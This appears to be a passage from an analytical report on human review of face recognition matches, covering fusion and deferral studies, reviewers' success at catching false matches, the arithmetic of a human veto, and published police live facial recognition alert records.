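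Pairing people with each other could also beat the machine. When the researchers chose the pairings that gave the best overall result, people averaged 0.973 on the 84 pairs, about the same as selective fusion. People paired at random averaged 0.946, about the same as the machine alone.

### How far to trust the limits

Phillips and colleagues used the same answers to measure each person's accuracy, choose the limit, and score the result. A participant who did well on these 84 pairs partly by luck would look like a good partner and also raise the team's score, but that luck wouldn't carry over to new pairs. A fairer test would choose the partners and the limit on one set of pairs and score the teams on another. Selective fusion improved on averaging everybody by only 0.007 on the larger test, so it would not take much luck to produce that gain.

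The two limits also differ by a factor of two. Some of the difference could be chance, because one badly judged pair can change the AUC a lot on the smaller test. Another part comes from using AUC as the measure, because a gap of 0.1 is a modest difference in skill between 0.6 and 0.7 but a very large one between 0.89 and 0.99.

Measured in d′, the weakest person who still helped had about 65% of the machine's sensitivity on the 84 pairs and about 43% on the 20 pairs. Under the plain-averaging formula, those are the break-even points for error correlations of roughly 0.37 and 0.02. The correlations are approximate because stretching the machine's scores to fit the rating scale does not give exactly equal weights. If an algorithm has an AUC of 0.999, a person would need an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 to reach 43% to 65% of its d′, so the largest useful gap would be somewhere between 0.02 and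 0.09. An agency that applied the 0.188 limit to this algorithm would accept people with an AUC as low as 0.81, who would make the combined result less accurate than the algorithm alone.

The age of the two networks is a serious problem for the study, because both are far weaker than the algorithms agencies can buy now. If the machine had been one of the 2019 algorithms with a perfect score on the 20 pairs, no participant could have raised the AUC, and the less accurate ones could only have lowered it. The study shows that a person can be less accurate than a good algorithm and still improve the result, but it can't show that anyone improves the results of 2026 algorithms.

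The weak participants may not have needed to be excluded. Selective fusion gives a person's judgment a weight of either one half or zero. With the best weights, adding a weaker judge never makes the team less accurate, and a weight of, say, one tenth may help a little. The proximal accuracy rule is therefore partly a result of averaging with equal weights.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined people's and machines' answers, and their confidence in them, using logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate the weights from the data. In one task the judges named objects in photographs blurred by noise, and in the other they told real summaries of neuroscience studies from versions with altered results. Adding a person improved every team of one or two machines in the photograph task,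 and every team of up to three language models in the neuroscience task, although the models were more accurate than the people. In the neuroscience task, the improvement depended on using each judge's confidence. But the researchers chose language models with only a small lead over people, because they expected that people could add nothing to a vastly better machine. Face recognition algorithms may already be that much better than people on good photographs.

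An agency could also improve the human judgment before combining it with the algorithm's. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had 113 people rate the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. Averaging a person's own three ratings improved accuracy, and averaging ratings from three different people improved it more. This gain may not carry over to a team with an algorithm, because averaging cancels the noise peculiar to each reviewer but not the errors they all share with the algorithm. As a result, r rises in the same proportion as H, so if r equals H/A for one reviewer, it also equals H/A for the average of a hundred.

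If one reviewer improves accuracy, more reviewers improve it further. In the earlier example with r = 0.25, plain averaging with one reviewer reduced d′ from 4 to 3.79. Three reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.4 with one another have a joint H of 2.58, and their combined errors correlate at 0.32 with the algorithm's. Plain averaging then raises d′ from 4 to 4.05.

All these results depend on people rating the pairs without seeing the algorithm's answer. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* that when people did see it, the human-algorithm teams performed closest to the least efficient ways of combining two judges. Fusion also needs a human rating for every pair, which is possible for a forensic laboratory working on one case but not for a search that makes 180,000 comparisons.

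### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Selective deferral saves most of that work. The agency sets two thresholds instead of one. The algorithm accepts pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and passes the rest to a person, who can accept or reject them. The person can therefore accept a true match that the algorithm would have missed, which a reviewer who can only veto the algorithm's matches cannot do.

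In the example with A = 4, H = 2 and unrelated errors, having a person review only the borderline pairs gives most of the benefit of fusing every pair. With equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs and a threshold midway between the two curves, the algorithm alone gets 2.3% of pairs wrong, and fusing every pair with the best weights lowers that to 1.3%. Suppose instead that the person decides only the pairs that score within about 0.4 standard deviations of the threshold, which is one pair in 20. The algorithm would get 31% of these wrong, and the person gets 16% wrong. The overall error rate falls to 1.6%, so reviewing 5% of the pairs achieves about 70% of the reduction from fusing them all.

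A less accurate person can still improve the result because even an excellent algorithm's score gives very little information about pairs near the threshold. A mediocre judge can beat the algorithm there if their accuracy doesn't drop on those pairs. If the person's and the algorithm's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the person's accuracy would drop, and at the threshold itself they would be guessing.

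Current algorithms would leave people few pairs to decide. The four commercial algorithms in the study by Edakoth and colleagues missed at most 1% of mated pairs at every threshold from one false match in 1,000 to one in a million. If people judged only the scores between those two settings, they would see at most 1% of genuine travellers and about one in 1,000 random impostors. Untrained volunteers still achieved a d′ of 1.24 when the non-mated pairs were those the algorithms rated most similar, so they may well be able to help. But the study was not designed to test deferring pairs to people. All its mated pairs scored higher than any of its non-mated pairs, so a stricter threshold would have separated them perfectly without a reviewer.

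Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, tested a form of deferral. They used three published research networks and four collections of 6,000 face pairs each, made difficult by ageing, head angle, surgical masks or poor image quality. Sixty people with no special experience judged pairs on which the networks had low certainty, without seeing the networks' answers, and moved a slider to show how certain they were. If a network's certainty was below 37% and the person was clearly more certain, the person's answer replaced the network's.

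Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and collection and stayed the same in the twelfth. Most gains were tiny. The biggest was for the weakest network on masked faces, where accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.9%. People decided 1,871 of the 6,000 pairs in that case, and 141 more pairs were judged correctly. On the same masked faces, a better network passed 778 pairs to people, and four more were judged correctly. With the best network on the ageing collection, people decided only 17 pairs, and six more were judged correctly.

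The yield was low partly because people were more accurate than the networks only on pairs where the networks' certainty was below 10%, but under the rule they reviewed pairs with certainty up to 37%. A narrower band would have saved much of their time. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the paper doesn't report choosing its cut-offs on pairs separate from those used to measure them. It reports only total accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people mostly corrected missed matches or mostly rejected false ones, a difference that matters to somebody wrongly matched to a crime-scene photograph.

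## Can reviewers catch the errors that better algorithms still make?

Untrained reviewers notice most of the false matches that current algorithms make. They notice a smaller share as thresholds rise and algorithms improve, because the false matches that remain are between people who look very alike.

### Why the remaining errors are harder

If the threshold lets through one in 100 pairs of different people, two people may match because they share a beard and an expression. At one in a million, only the most similar strangers still match. False matches also look more alike when the gallery is larger, because the best-matching stranger among millions looks far more like the person sought than the best-matching stranger among 1,000.

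If an algorithm's similarity scores were unrelated to how alike faces look to reviewers, a one-in-a-million false match would be as easy for them to reject as two people chosen at random. How much harder it is to reject in practice depends on r, the correlation between human and algorithm errors used in the last section.

Suppose r is 0.25 and the reviewer has a d′ of 2 on randomly chosen pairs. Non-mated pairs that pass a one-in-1,000 threshold score, on average, about 3.4 standard deviations above the typical non-mated pair on the algorithm's scale. On the reviewer's scale, they average about 0.8 standard deviations above it (0.25 × 3.4), which lowers the reviewer's d′ on these pairs to about 1.2. At a one-in-a-million threshold, the pairs that pass average about 5 standard deviations above the typical pair on the algorithm's scale, and the reviewer's d′ falls to about 0.8.

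### A test with current commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues measured this effect with four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. They used each algorithm to compare passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people with one another, which took about 2.2 million comparisons. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that let through one non-mated pair in 1,000, in 10,000, in 100,000 and in a million. These four thresholds define three bands of false matches. The rates imply that, for each algorithm, the loosest band holds about 2,000 pairs and the strictest about 20.

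The researchers took the three highest-scoring non-mated pairs from each band and added three mated pairs. Each of the 801 volunteers judged the 12 pairs chosen for one algorithm, in random order, on a seven-point scale. They had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. "Not sure" counted as "different".

The table shows how often reviewers accepted a false match. The middle row and the figures for single algorithms are approximate because they are calculated from the published d′ and c.

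| False match rate at the edges of the band | All reviewers | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Algorithm C | Algorithm D | d′, all reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% | 1.24 |

Reviewers also accepted only 67% of the mated pairs, so a "same" judgment multiplied the odds that a pair was mated by about 8 in the loosest band (0.67 divided by 0.085) but by only about 3 in the strictest.

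In Edakoth and colleagues' figures, reviewers' detection of false positives fell from about 91% to 79% at the highest threshold, so the share of false matches they let through more than doubled. In their discussion, the researchers mistakenly write that detection itself "dropped by more than half," though elsewhere in the same discussion they correctly put it at about 80% at that threshold. The drop does not justify loose thresholds, since a hundred times fewer false matches reach the reviewer in the strictest band than in the loosest.

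They also report that reviewers became less cautious in the strictest band, where c fell from 0.46 to 0.18, but c fell because that band contained more convincing look-alikes. Reviewers saw the bands shuffled together, so they could not have changed their standard from one to the next. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, it falls whenever the non-mated curve moves towards the mated one, even if the reviewer's standard stays the same.

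The percentages depend heavily on the choice of pairs. The three highest-scoring pairs in a band are its hardest, so reviewers would probably reject more of the band's ordinary false matches. The mated pairs were the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest threshold, so 67% probably understates how often reviewers accept a typical genuine pair. Because the sets for the four algorithms overlapped, the whole study used only six different mated pairs and, in the strictest band, nine different non-mated pairs. With 801 reviewers, the estimates for those faces are precise, but they may not apply to other faces.

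Reviewers could easily face worse conditions at work than in this test. All the photographs were frontal, sharp and evenly lit, and the volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided. Only a quarter of the pairs they saw were mated, whereas at an airport nearly every traveller is genuine. People may miss more non-mated pairs when such pairs are rare. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) report that people rejected 64% of the non-mated pairs on a test with 200 mated and 20 non-mated pairs, against 75% to 80% on three tests with equal numbers. Those tests used different photographs, so the mix of pairs may not explain the whole gap.

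Edakoth and colleagues could not test reviewers on false matches rarer than one in a million because their photo collection was too small to supply them. A search of 19 million photographs will often produce such matches, and the researchers expect reviewers to do worse on them.

They also suggest that agencies choosing an algorithm should consider how easily people catch its mistakes. In the strictest band, reviewers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from algorithm C as from A or D. The idea is sensible, but three pairs per algorithm in each band are too few to rank products. An algorithm that matched people who look nothing alike would also do very well on this measure, so it is only useful for comparing algorithms that make equally many errors.

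### Candidate lists

Reviewers' performance probably also drops on candidate lists from searches. Edakoth and colleagues tested only single pairs, but they expect the drop to extend to searches, and they cite earlier research showing that newer algorithms can make human review harder. The likely reason is that a better algorithm fills its list with people who resemble the person sought, while a poorer one includes faces that are easy to rule out. The better algorithm should also put the right person on the list more often, so the harder review is no reason to choose the poorer one.

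Reviewers struggled with candidate lists even with the software of a decade ago. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, people reviewed lists like those passport offices use to look for identity fraud. They were wrong on more than half of the trials with adult faces, whose photographs were on average 9.7 years apart, and did worse with children and adolescents. Experts do better but still make many errors. In the comparison of super-recognizers, examiners and open-source networks cited in the last section, students scored 46% on a candidate-list test, forensic examiners 69% and seven super-recognizers 76%.

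### Mistakes that people rarely share with algorithms

The evidence so far concerns false matches that get past strict thresholds. People reject nearly all the false matches that occur at loose ones. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) tested two open research networks on 5,460 pairs of photographs from a collection balanced by sex and across Black, Asian and White faces. At least one network was wrong on 363 pairs, including 126 false matches. Three crowd workers judged each of the 363 pairs, and their averaged answers were wrong on only 6 of the 126 false matches, or 4.8%.

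But each network falsely matched more than one non-mated pair in 80. That is over ten times the rate at the loosest threshold in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, so the falsely matched pairs must have included many that were easy to tell apart. Averaging three people's answers also removes some individual mistakes. The 4.8% is therefore compatible with the 21%, and both fit the idea that reviewers' success depends on how strict the threshold is.

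The crowd workers were much worse at recognising mated pairs. They rejected about 30% of the 327 they saw, most of which at least one network had missed too. They were more likely to reject a mated pair if both networks had missed it than if only one had. When both networks made a false match, the workers were often less certain but still nearly always right.

Knoche and Rigoll's test of deferral left open whether people mainly correct missed matches or mainly reject false ones. Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues partly answered this when they calculated the effect of having people review a tenth of the pairs, starting with those on which the networks disagreed or were least certain. Accuracy rose by about 3 points from 93.5%, and 98 of the 148 corrected errors were false matches. An agency that sets a stricter threshold would have fewer false matches to correct, so the proportion would differ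 there.

The reviewer's race also mattered. White crowd workers made errors on 10% of the pairs of White faces and 45% of the pairs of Black faces, while Black crowd workers made errors on 55% of the White pairs and 4% of the Black pairs. Asian crowd workers showed no advantage with Asian faces. The groups judged different pairs, so some of these differences could come from the pairs themselves. Still, gaps this large suggest that some reviewers are much more likely than others to miss a false match between two Black men.

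People are quickest to reject a match when the two faces differ in apparent sex or race, but algorithms can be insensitive to both. Hancock and colleagues used image software to change the apparent sex of faces, then compared each altered face with an unaltered photograph of the same person. Of six commercial systems tested in 2019, five still declared a match for at least 88% of the altered faces. When the software made White men look Black, the systems still matched between 0.5% and 76% of the faces, depending on the system. The system that did best on ordinary tests, making six errors in 700 trials, also accepted the most altered faces.

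The altered images are a poor model of real false matches. Each one was still the same person's face with a uniform change added, so Hancock and colleagues call the matches surprising rather than necessarily wrong. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) report in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that in real searches, the top wrong candidate seldom belongs to a different demographic group from the person sought. They add that in documented false arrests, the arrested person consistently came from the same group as the person in the search image. A reviewer's ability to spot an obvious demographic mismatch would not have helped these people.

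### Moles, scars and identical twins

A reviewer might add more by looking at skin marks, which at least some algorithms ignore. Identical twins, the extreme case of look-alikes, often differ in their moles and freckles. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 NIST test in which most algorithms accepted one twin as the other 98% to 99% of the time, with the threshold set to accept one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people. The best algorithm did so 47.5% of the time.

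Zang and colleagues collected photographs of 80 sets of celebrity twins, 43 of which have a mark that tells the two apart. For three of these 43 sets, they erased the mark from one twin's photographs and ran them through a widely used open network again, and the results hardly changed. The distance between the templates of each photograph and its edited copy was almost zero, so the mark contributes almost nothing to the template.

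One cause may be that developers commonly flip training images left to right. The same mole then appears on either cheek, and the network probably learns to ignore which cheek it is on. But when Zang and colleagues retrained the network without flipping, accuracy on twins rose only from 76.5% to 78.6%, which is within the margin of error. They also suspect that the training data contain too few twins for a network to learn what distinguishes them. These are research networks that use images 112 pixels square, and a commercial algorithm could perform differently.

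People use moles, scars and freckles to tell twins apart. Zang and colleagues describe an experiment by Biswas and colleagues in which 25 people, with no time limit, judged whether each of 100 pairs of photographs showed one person or twins. They were right 93% of the time on average. They cited these marks for over 40% of the pairs they got right and only 15% of those they got wrong. They were more often wrong when they relied on eyes, noses and lips.

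Those were frontal studio photographs with plenty of detail, and people lose their advantage when the pictures are less helpful. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2023), 87 students and a neural network judged pairs of photographs, some showing identical twins and some with one head turned by 45° or 90°. The network was more accurate than nearly all the students in every condition. Trained examiners would probably have done better than the students, but for the police the main difficulty is likely to be the image, because a scar can expose a false match only if the security camera recorded it.

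### Do better reviewers share more of the algorithm's errors?

Estimates vary widely on how much people and algorithms agree about which strangers look alike. Hancock and colleagues found that human accuracy on each pair correlated with the scores of the six commercial systems at an average of 0.41 for mated pairs and 0.27 for non-mated ones. In the forensic proficiency test with ten open-source networks, the correlation was 0.27 for mated pairs but −0.19 for non-mated pairs, so the strangers who looked most alike to people tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks. Human review would then complement an algorithm almost ideally, but the test had only seven non-mated pairs.

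The results from Edakoth and colleagues suggest a higher correlation. In the bell-curve model, the drop in reviewers' d′ from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest requires a correlation of about 0.5. This estimate is also rough, with nine to twelve pairs per band, but it should count for more than the others because, of the three studies, only this one chose its pairs from the false matches of current commercial algorithms at realistic thresholds.

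Agencies can also choose better reviewers, but a reviewer who sees faces more as the algorithm does might repeat more of its mistakes. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared the judgments of 4,000 people with those of commercial and open-source algorithms. People who were naturally better at recognising faces agreed with the algorithms at least 15% more often, depending on the algorithm, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

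Higher agreement between good recognizers and the algorithm doesn't show that they share its errors. Two accurate judges will agree more often than an accurate and an inaccurate one because both are usually right. Testing for shared errors requires analyzing mated and non-mated pairs separately, as was done in the proficiency test. Forensic examiners agreed with the networks more than other people did on mated pairs (a correlation of 0.40 against 0.27) but not on non-mated ones (−0.21 against −0.19). This thin evidence suggests that choosing skilled reviewers doesn't reduce an agency's ability to catch false matches.

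### Checking one algorithm against others

Algorithms also disagree with one another. The six systems that Hancock and colleagues tested agreed less about non-mated pairs (an average correlation of 0.57) than about mated ones (0.72). Software could use such disagreement to help detect when the person sought isn't in the gallery, which is part of the reviewer's job.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, propose running each search through ten networks. If all ten rank the same person first, the system treats that person as the match. If even one ranks somebody else first, the system reports that the person is probably not in the gallery. An enrolled person should rank first in every network's results, while chance resemblances should differ from network to network. With good photographs of people who were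 not enrolled, the ten networks returned about four different people on average. For enrolled people, they almost always returned the same one.

The researchers tested this with mugshots of Black men and galleries of up to about 13,000 people. They blurred or shrank some of the search images to imitate photos from poor cameras.

| Search image | Method | Enrolled people recognised as enrolled | Absent people flagged as absent |
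|---|---|---|---|
| Good mugshot | Ten networks agree | 99.9–100% | 92–94% |
| Good mugshot | Fixed threshold | 99–99.8% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels | Ten networks agree | 28–46% | 97–98% |
| Shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels | Fixed threshold | 0.6–1.7% | 100% |

An ordinary threshold works better than the consensus check on good photographs. The consensus check is more useful on poor ones, where a threshold chosen for good photographs rejects almost everybody, but the check still misses more than half of enrolled people. A threshold retuned for each image quality matched the consensus check's overall accuracy on the poor images, but an agency cannot know in advance how bad the next image will be.

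Pangelinan and colleagues also report that when the ten networks agreed on an enrolled person, they named the right one 97% to 100% of the time. That figure excludes searches for people who aren't enrolled. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with good photographs and only 100 of the people sought are in the gallery. The check would pass all 100 of those, but also about 54 of the 900 others, so roughly one accepted result in three would be wrong. A reviewer or a threshold would still have to reject those wrong matches.

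An earlier method from the same research group needs only one network. Bhatta and colleagues check where the top candidate's other photographs rank. Those photographs should also rank near the top if the candidate is the person sought, but much lower if the match came from a similar expression or the lighting. A small neural network makes the decision from the ranks of three additional photographs, so the gallery must hold at least four of each candidate. The large gallery that NIST uses averages about two per person.

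Neither method has yet been tested on a gallery as large as those police use. The ten networks shared a design and a training set and differed only in their random starting values, so they may agree on the same wrong person more often than products from ten companies would. A gallery of millions is also much more likely to include a stranger who looks enough like the person sought to rank first in all ten searches. That stranger would probably fool a human reviewer too.

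## What does a human veto do to the error rates?

A reviewer with a veto sees only the matches that the algorithm passes on, so the veto can reduce false matches and increase missed ones, but not the reverse. Which effect is larger depends partly on the reviewer's skill but mostly on how many of the algorithm's matches were wrong.

### The arithmetic

Let f be the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return a false match, and m the share of searches for enrolled people that miss them. Let a be the share of false matches that the reviewer wrongly accepts, and b the share of true matches that the reviewer wrongly rejects. With a veto,

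false positive rate = f × a

miss rate = m + (1 − m) × b

Edakoth and colleagues tested untrained volunteers, who accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches and 67% of the mated pairs, so a = 0.21 and b = 0.33. Suppose reviewers with these error rates check the results of 10,000 searches, half of them for people who are in the gallery.

In one version, the photographs are good and the system has a threshold. It returns a false match in 0.3% of searches for people who are not enrolled, a limit NIST uses in its tests, and misses 1% of enrolled people. The leading algorithms miss far fewer, but 1% is plausible for an older product. In the other version, the photographs are poor, there is no threshold, and the reviewer always gets the top candidate. The right person comes first in 95% of searches for enrolled people, about the rate the best algorithm of March 2023 achieved on profile mugshots.

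| | Good photographs, threshold | Poor photographs, top candidate always returned |
|---|---|---|
| False matches before review | 15 | 5,000 |
| True matches before review | 4,950 | 4,750 |
| False matches the veto removes | about 12 | 3,950 |
| True matches the veto discards | about 1,634 | about 1,568 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 0.7% | 72% |
| False matches left | about 3 | 1,050 |
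| True matches left | about 3,316 | about 3,182 |

(With poor photographs, the 250 searches that rank somebody else above the right person also return a false match. Counting them raises the 72% to 73%.)

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns. With good photographs, they are wrong in more than 99 of every 100 rejections, because almost all the matches they review are true. If they rejected matches at random, they would be right 0.3% of the time with good photographs and 51% of the time with poor ones, so they do better than chance in both cases.

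With good photographs, even a much better reviewer would reject far more true matches than false ones. A reviewer with a 5% error rate on both kinds would remove about 14 of the 15 false matches but also about 248 true ones, so only about 5% of their rejections would be right.

The agency could also reduce false positives by raising the algorithm's threshold, at no operating cost. With good photographs, the veto cuts the false positive rate from 0.3% to 0.063% but raises the miss rate from 1% to about 34%. If the scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, a higher threshold could achieve the same 0.063% while missing only about 3% of enrolled people. The 3% is approximate because it depends on the far tails of the curves, but the gap between 3% and 34% is too large for that to matter.

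With poor photographs, raising the match threshold is a weaker substitute for human review, because true matches also score low. When Pangelinan and colleagues tested badly shrunken mugshots, an ordinary threshold rejected more than 98% of the people who were in the gallery. A reviewer's veto is useful in such cases, although about one in four of the matches that remain is still false.

In the first case, reviewers also make about 420 comparisons for each false match they remove, compared with about 2.5 in the second. NIST notes that agencies may set a threshold to limit how many candidates go to reviewers.

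### How much worse must a false match be?

An agency might still want a veto that is usually wrong, if a false match does far more harm than a missed one. The break-even cost ratio is how many times worse a false match must be for the veto to be worth it. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false matches that reach the reviewer. The veto discards b × T true matches and removes (1 − a) × F false ones, so

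break-even ratio = (b × T) / ((1 − a) × F)

The break-even ratio is b / (1 − a), which depends on the reviewer's skill, multiplied by T / F, the odds that a match reaching the reviewer is true. The volunteers' rates make b / (1 − a) equal to 0.42. The odds are 330 to 1 with good photographs and about even with poor ones, so the volunteers' break-even ratio is about 138 with good photographs and 0.4 with poor ones. For the reviewer with 5% errors, it is about 17 with good photographs.

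With poor photographs, the veto is worthwhile even for an agency that considers a lost lead twice as bad as a false match. With good photographs, it is worthwhile only if the agency is willing to lose 138 true leads to avoid one false match. For comparison, the English jurist William Blackstone held in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

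Blackstone compared wrongful punishments with escapes, and a face match is a long way from either, so a fair ratio has to follow both errors to the same stage of a case. If officers arrest people on the strength of a match alone, a false match means the arrest of an innocent person. Losing 138 true leads to prevent one such arrest may be acceptable if the leads concern shoplifting, but probably not if they concern murder. If officers treat the match only as a lead, and one false lead in 20 would end in an arrest, the veto loses about 2,760 true leads for each wrongful arrest it prevents. The more reliably the later steps of an investigation protect innocent people, the less a veto at the first step is worth. Fewer culprits escape than leads are lost, however, because some of the leads would have gone nowhere and police would have found some of the culprits in other ways.

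Adding a second reviewer, as UK forces often do, discards more true matches for each false match removed than adding the first does. If both reviewers must accept a match and their errors are independent, together they remove 96% of false matches and discard 55% of true ones. With good photographs, the second reviewer removes only two or three more false matches and discards about 1,090 more true ones, or about 440 for each false match removed. The first reviewer has already removed most of the false matches, so the matches that reach the second are even more likely to be true.

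### Which way the assumptions push

The volunteers' rates come from a test that differs from police work in several ways, and the differences don't all favour the same conclusion:

- Reviewers probably accept more than 67% of ordinary true matches, so the table makes the veto look too costly.
- The volunteers had no training. Trained reviewers should make fewer errors of both kinds, which again favours the veto.
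- False matches from a large gallery are harder than any in the test. Reviewers would probably catch fewer than 79% of these, so the table flatters the veto.
- Reviewers would do worse with poor photographs than the volunteers did with good ones, so the 72% is probably too high.
- The test's mix of pairs and its treatment of "not sure" answers both push the volunteers' rates towards rejection. A reviewer who knows that nearly every match is true, and lets doubtful ones through, would discard fewer true matches and catch fewer false ones.
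- Half of the people sought were in the gallery. If only one in 1,000 were, the system with good photographs and a threshold would return about 30 false matches and 10 true ones, and 88% of the reviewers' rejections would be right.

Only the last assumption could reverse the result for good photographs. Reviewers who catch 79% of the false matches in these photographs would have to reject fewer than one in 400 true matches for half of their rejections to be right. No group in the studies so far has come close to that with strangers' faces. The result for poor photographs is less secure. A reviewer who caught half of the false matches and rejected 40% of the true ones would be right 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

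### When the reviewer can overrule a rejection

Some reviewers have the opposite power. They see the people whom the algorithm turned away and may accept them, as an officer does at the desk beside an e-gate. Now the errors move the other way:

false positive rate = f + (1 − f) × a

miss rate = m × b

Overruling a refusal can only lower misses and raise false matches, and its value again depends on the mix of genuine travellers and impostors among those refused. Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through a gate, ten of them impostors. The gate stops all ten and also refuses 1% of the genuine travellers, about 100 people. Suppose the officer then accepts 67% of the refused genuine travellers and 8.5% of the impostors, the volunteers' rate for the easiest false matches. The officer admits 67 genuine travellers and, on average, slightly less than one impostor. The officer's review is worthwhile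 here unless admitting an impostor is more than about 79 times as bad as turning away a genuine traveller. That condition matters at a border, especially as impostors may choose the passport of somebody who looks like them, which makes them harder for the officer to detect.

In a search, the same power adds far more false matches than true ones. Suppose reviewers check the best candidate from every search that fell below the threshold in the example with good photographs. The pile holds 50 enrolled people and 4,985 absent ones. At the same rates, the reviewers recover about 34 true matches and add about 424 false ones. The algorithm alone produced 15 false matches. An operator who lowers the threshold after a search returns no candidates, as in the Clearview AI procedure, creates the same kind of pile.

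### What the police record about reviewed alerts

Live police cameras are the best place to look for these effects outside the laboratory because some forces publish their results. The cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and raise an alert when a score passes the threshold. An officer then decides whether to approach the person. Most alerts are correct, even though very few passers-by are on the list, because the thresholds are so strict.

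The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives the results of a trial that ended on October 31. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment by the London force and runs to October 16. The last column of the table applies the volunteers' error rates to these alerts, counting every alert as true unless it is listed as false.

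| | Alerts | False alerts | Share false | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 292 | 9 | 3.1% | about 13 |
| London, January–October 2026 | 2,878 | 17 | 0.6% | about 70 |

The Western Australian force advertises an error rate of 0.00065%, calculated by dividing the nine false alerts by all 1,380,882 faces scanned. That rate describes the risk to a passer-by, but a reviewer deciding about an alert needs the share of alerts that were false, which was 3.1%.

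Both deployments resemble the example with good photographs, but the balance was very different a few years ago. SE Londoner, a local news site, reports that 87.5% of London's alerts were false in 2020, which gives a break-even ratio of about 0.06. Reviewers with the volunteers' skill would have been well worth having then. *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites University of Essex research on earlier police deployments, in which 14 of 22 matches that led to stops were wrong. An officer had already approved those matches. If the officers had the volunteers' error rates, about 85% of the alerts must have been false before review, close to the London figure for 2020.

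In the extreme case, a trial produces no correct alerts, and a reviewer who rejects every alert makes no mistakes. British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By September the count had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026).

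Officers seem to stop few false alerts by looking at the pictures. In Western Australia they check every alert before acting on it, considering how similar the images are, the score and the conditions. Yet Police Commissioner Col Blanch said each of the nine false alerts led to an interaction, though none to an arrest, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026).

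London's list sorts false alerts into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed". The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, calls a false alert confirmed when officers discover the mistake after engaging with the person. If the operator spots the mistake without any engagement, it is just a false alert. London lists all 17 of its false alerts in 2026 as "confirmed". If the force follows these definitions, reviewers in the two places stopped none of 26 false alerts before an officer approached somebody. Reviewers who caught one false alert in five would have had only about a 0.3% chance of missing all 26.

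An earlier London figure is a little better. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the system falsely alerted on ten people, and officers didn't stop four of them, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers may have rejected those four matches or lost the people in a crowd, but the announcement doesn't give the reason.

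Officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested nobody. A false live alert therefore usually does far less harm than an arrest, though some stops are worse. SE Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. The harm may also fall unevenly. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts were of Black people, a number that the force considered too small to be statistically significant.

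The London list also suggests that officers don't discard true matches the way the volunteers did. Reviewers who rejected 33% of true matches would have dismissed more than 900 alerts in 2026, but the list shows no alert that an operator judged false without an engagement. Officers probably let nearly every alert through and find out who the person is by talking to them. When 99.4% of alerts are true, this is a sensible way to avoid losing true matches, but comparing the faces then removes hardly any errors. Officers catch the errors in conversation, using evidence other than the two faces.

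Neither force reports how many true matches its officers wrongly dismissed, and the official definitions would hide them. If an operator decides that the faces in a correct alert differ, the guidance classes it as a false alert, so the reviewer's mistake is recorded as the algorithm's. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) uses the same columns as London's list and also omits these errors. London also records "no action" for just over a third of its 2026 alerts without giving reasons. Most of these alerts must involve people whom officers spoke to and let go, since the list counts nearly all alerts as confirmed. In Western Australia, the published outcomes account for at most 287 of the 292 alerts.

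The College of Policing's guidance says that accuracy includes the decision of the "human in the loop", but it measures accuracy by the share of watchlisted passers-by who trigger an alert and the share of passers-by who trigger a false one. Neither rate would change if officers ignored every correct alert.

Police forces could measure reviewing officers' errors by adapting a test they already have for the cameras. To measure how often the cameras miss people, forces may put police staff on a "Blue Watchlist" and send them through the crowd. If the reviewing officers didn't know which alerts came from staff, the same test would show how many true matches they reject. Adding photographs of look-alikes to the watchlist would show how many false matches they accept.

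## Do people who see a better algorithm's answer match its accuracy?

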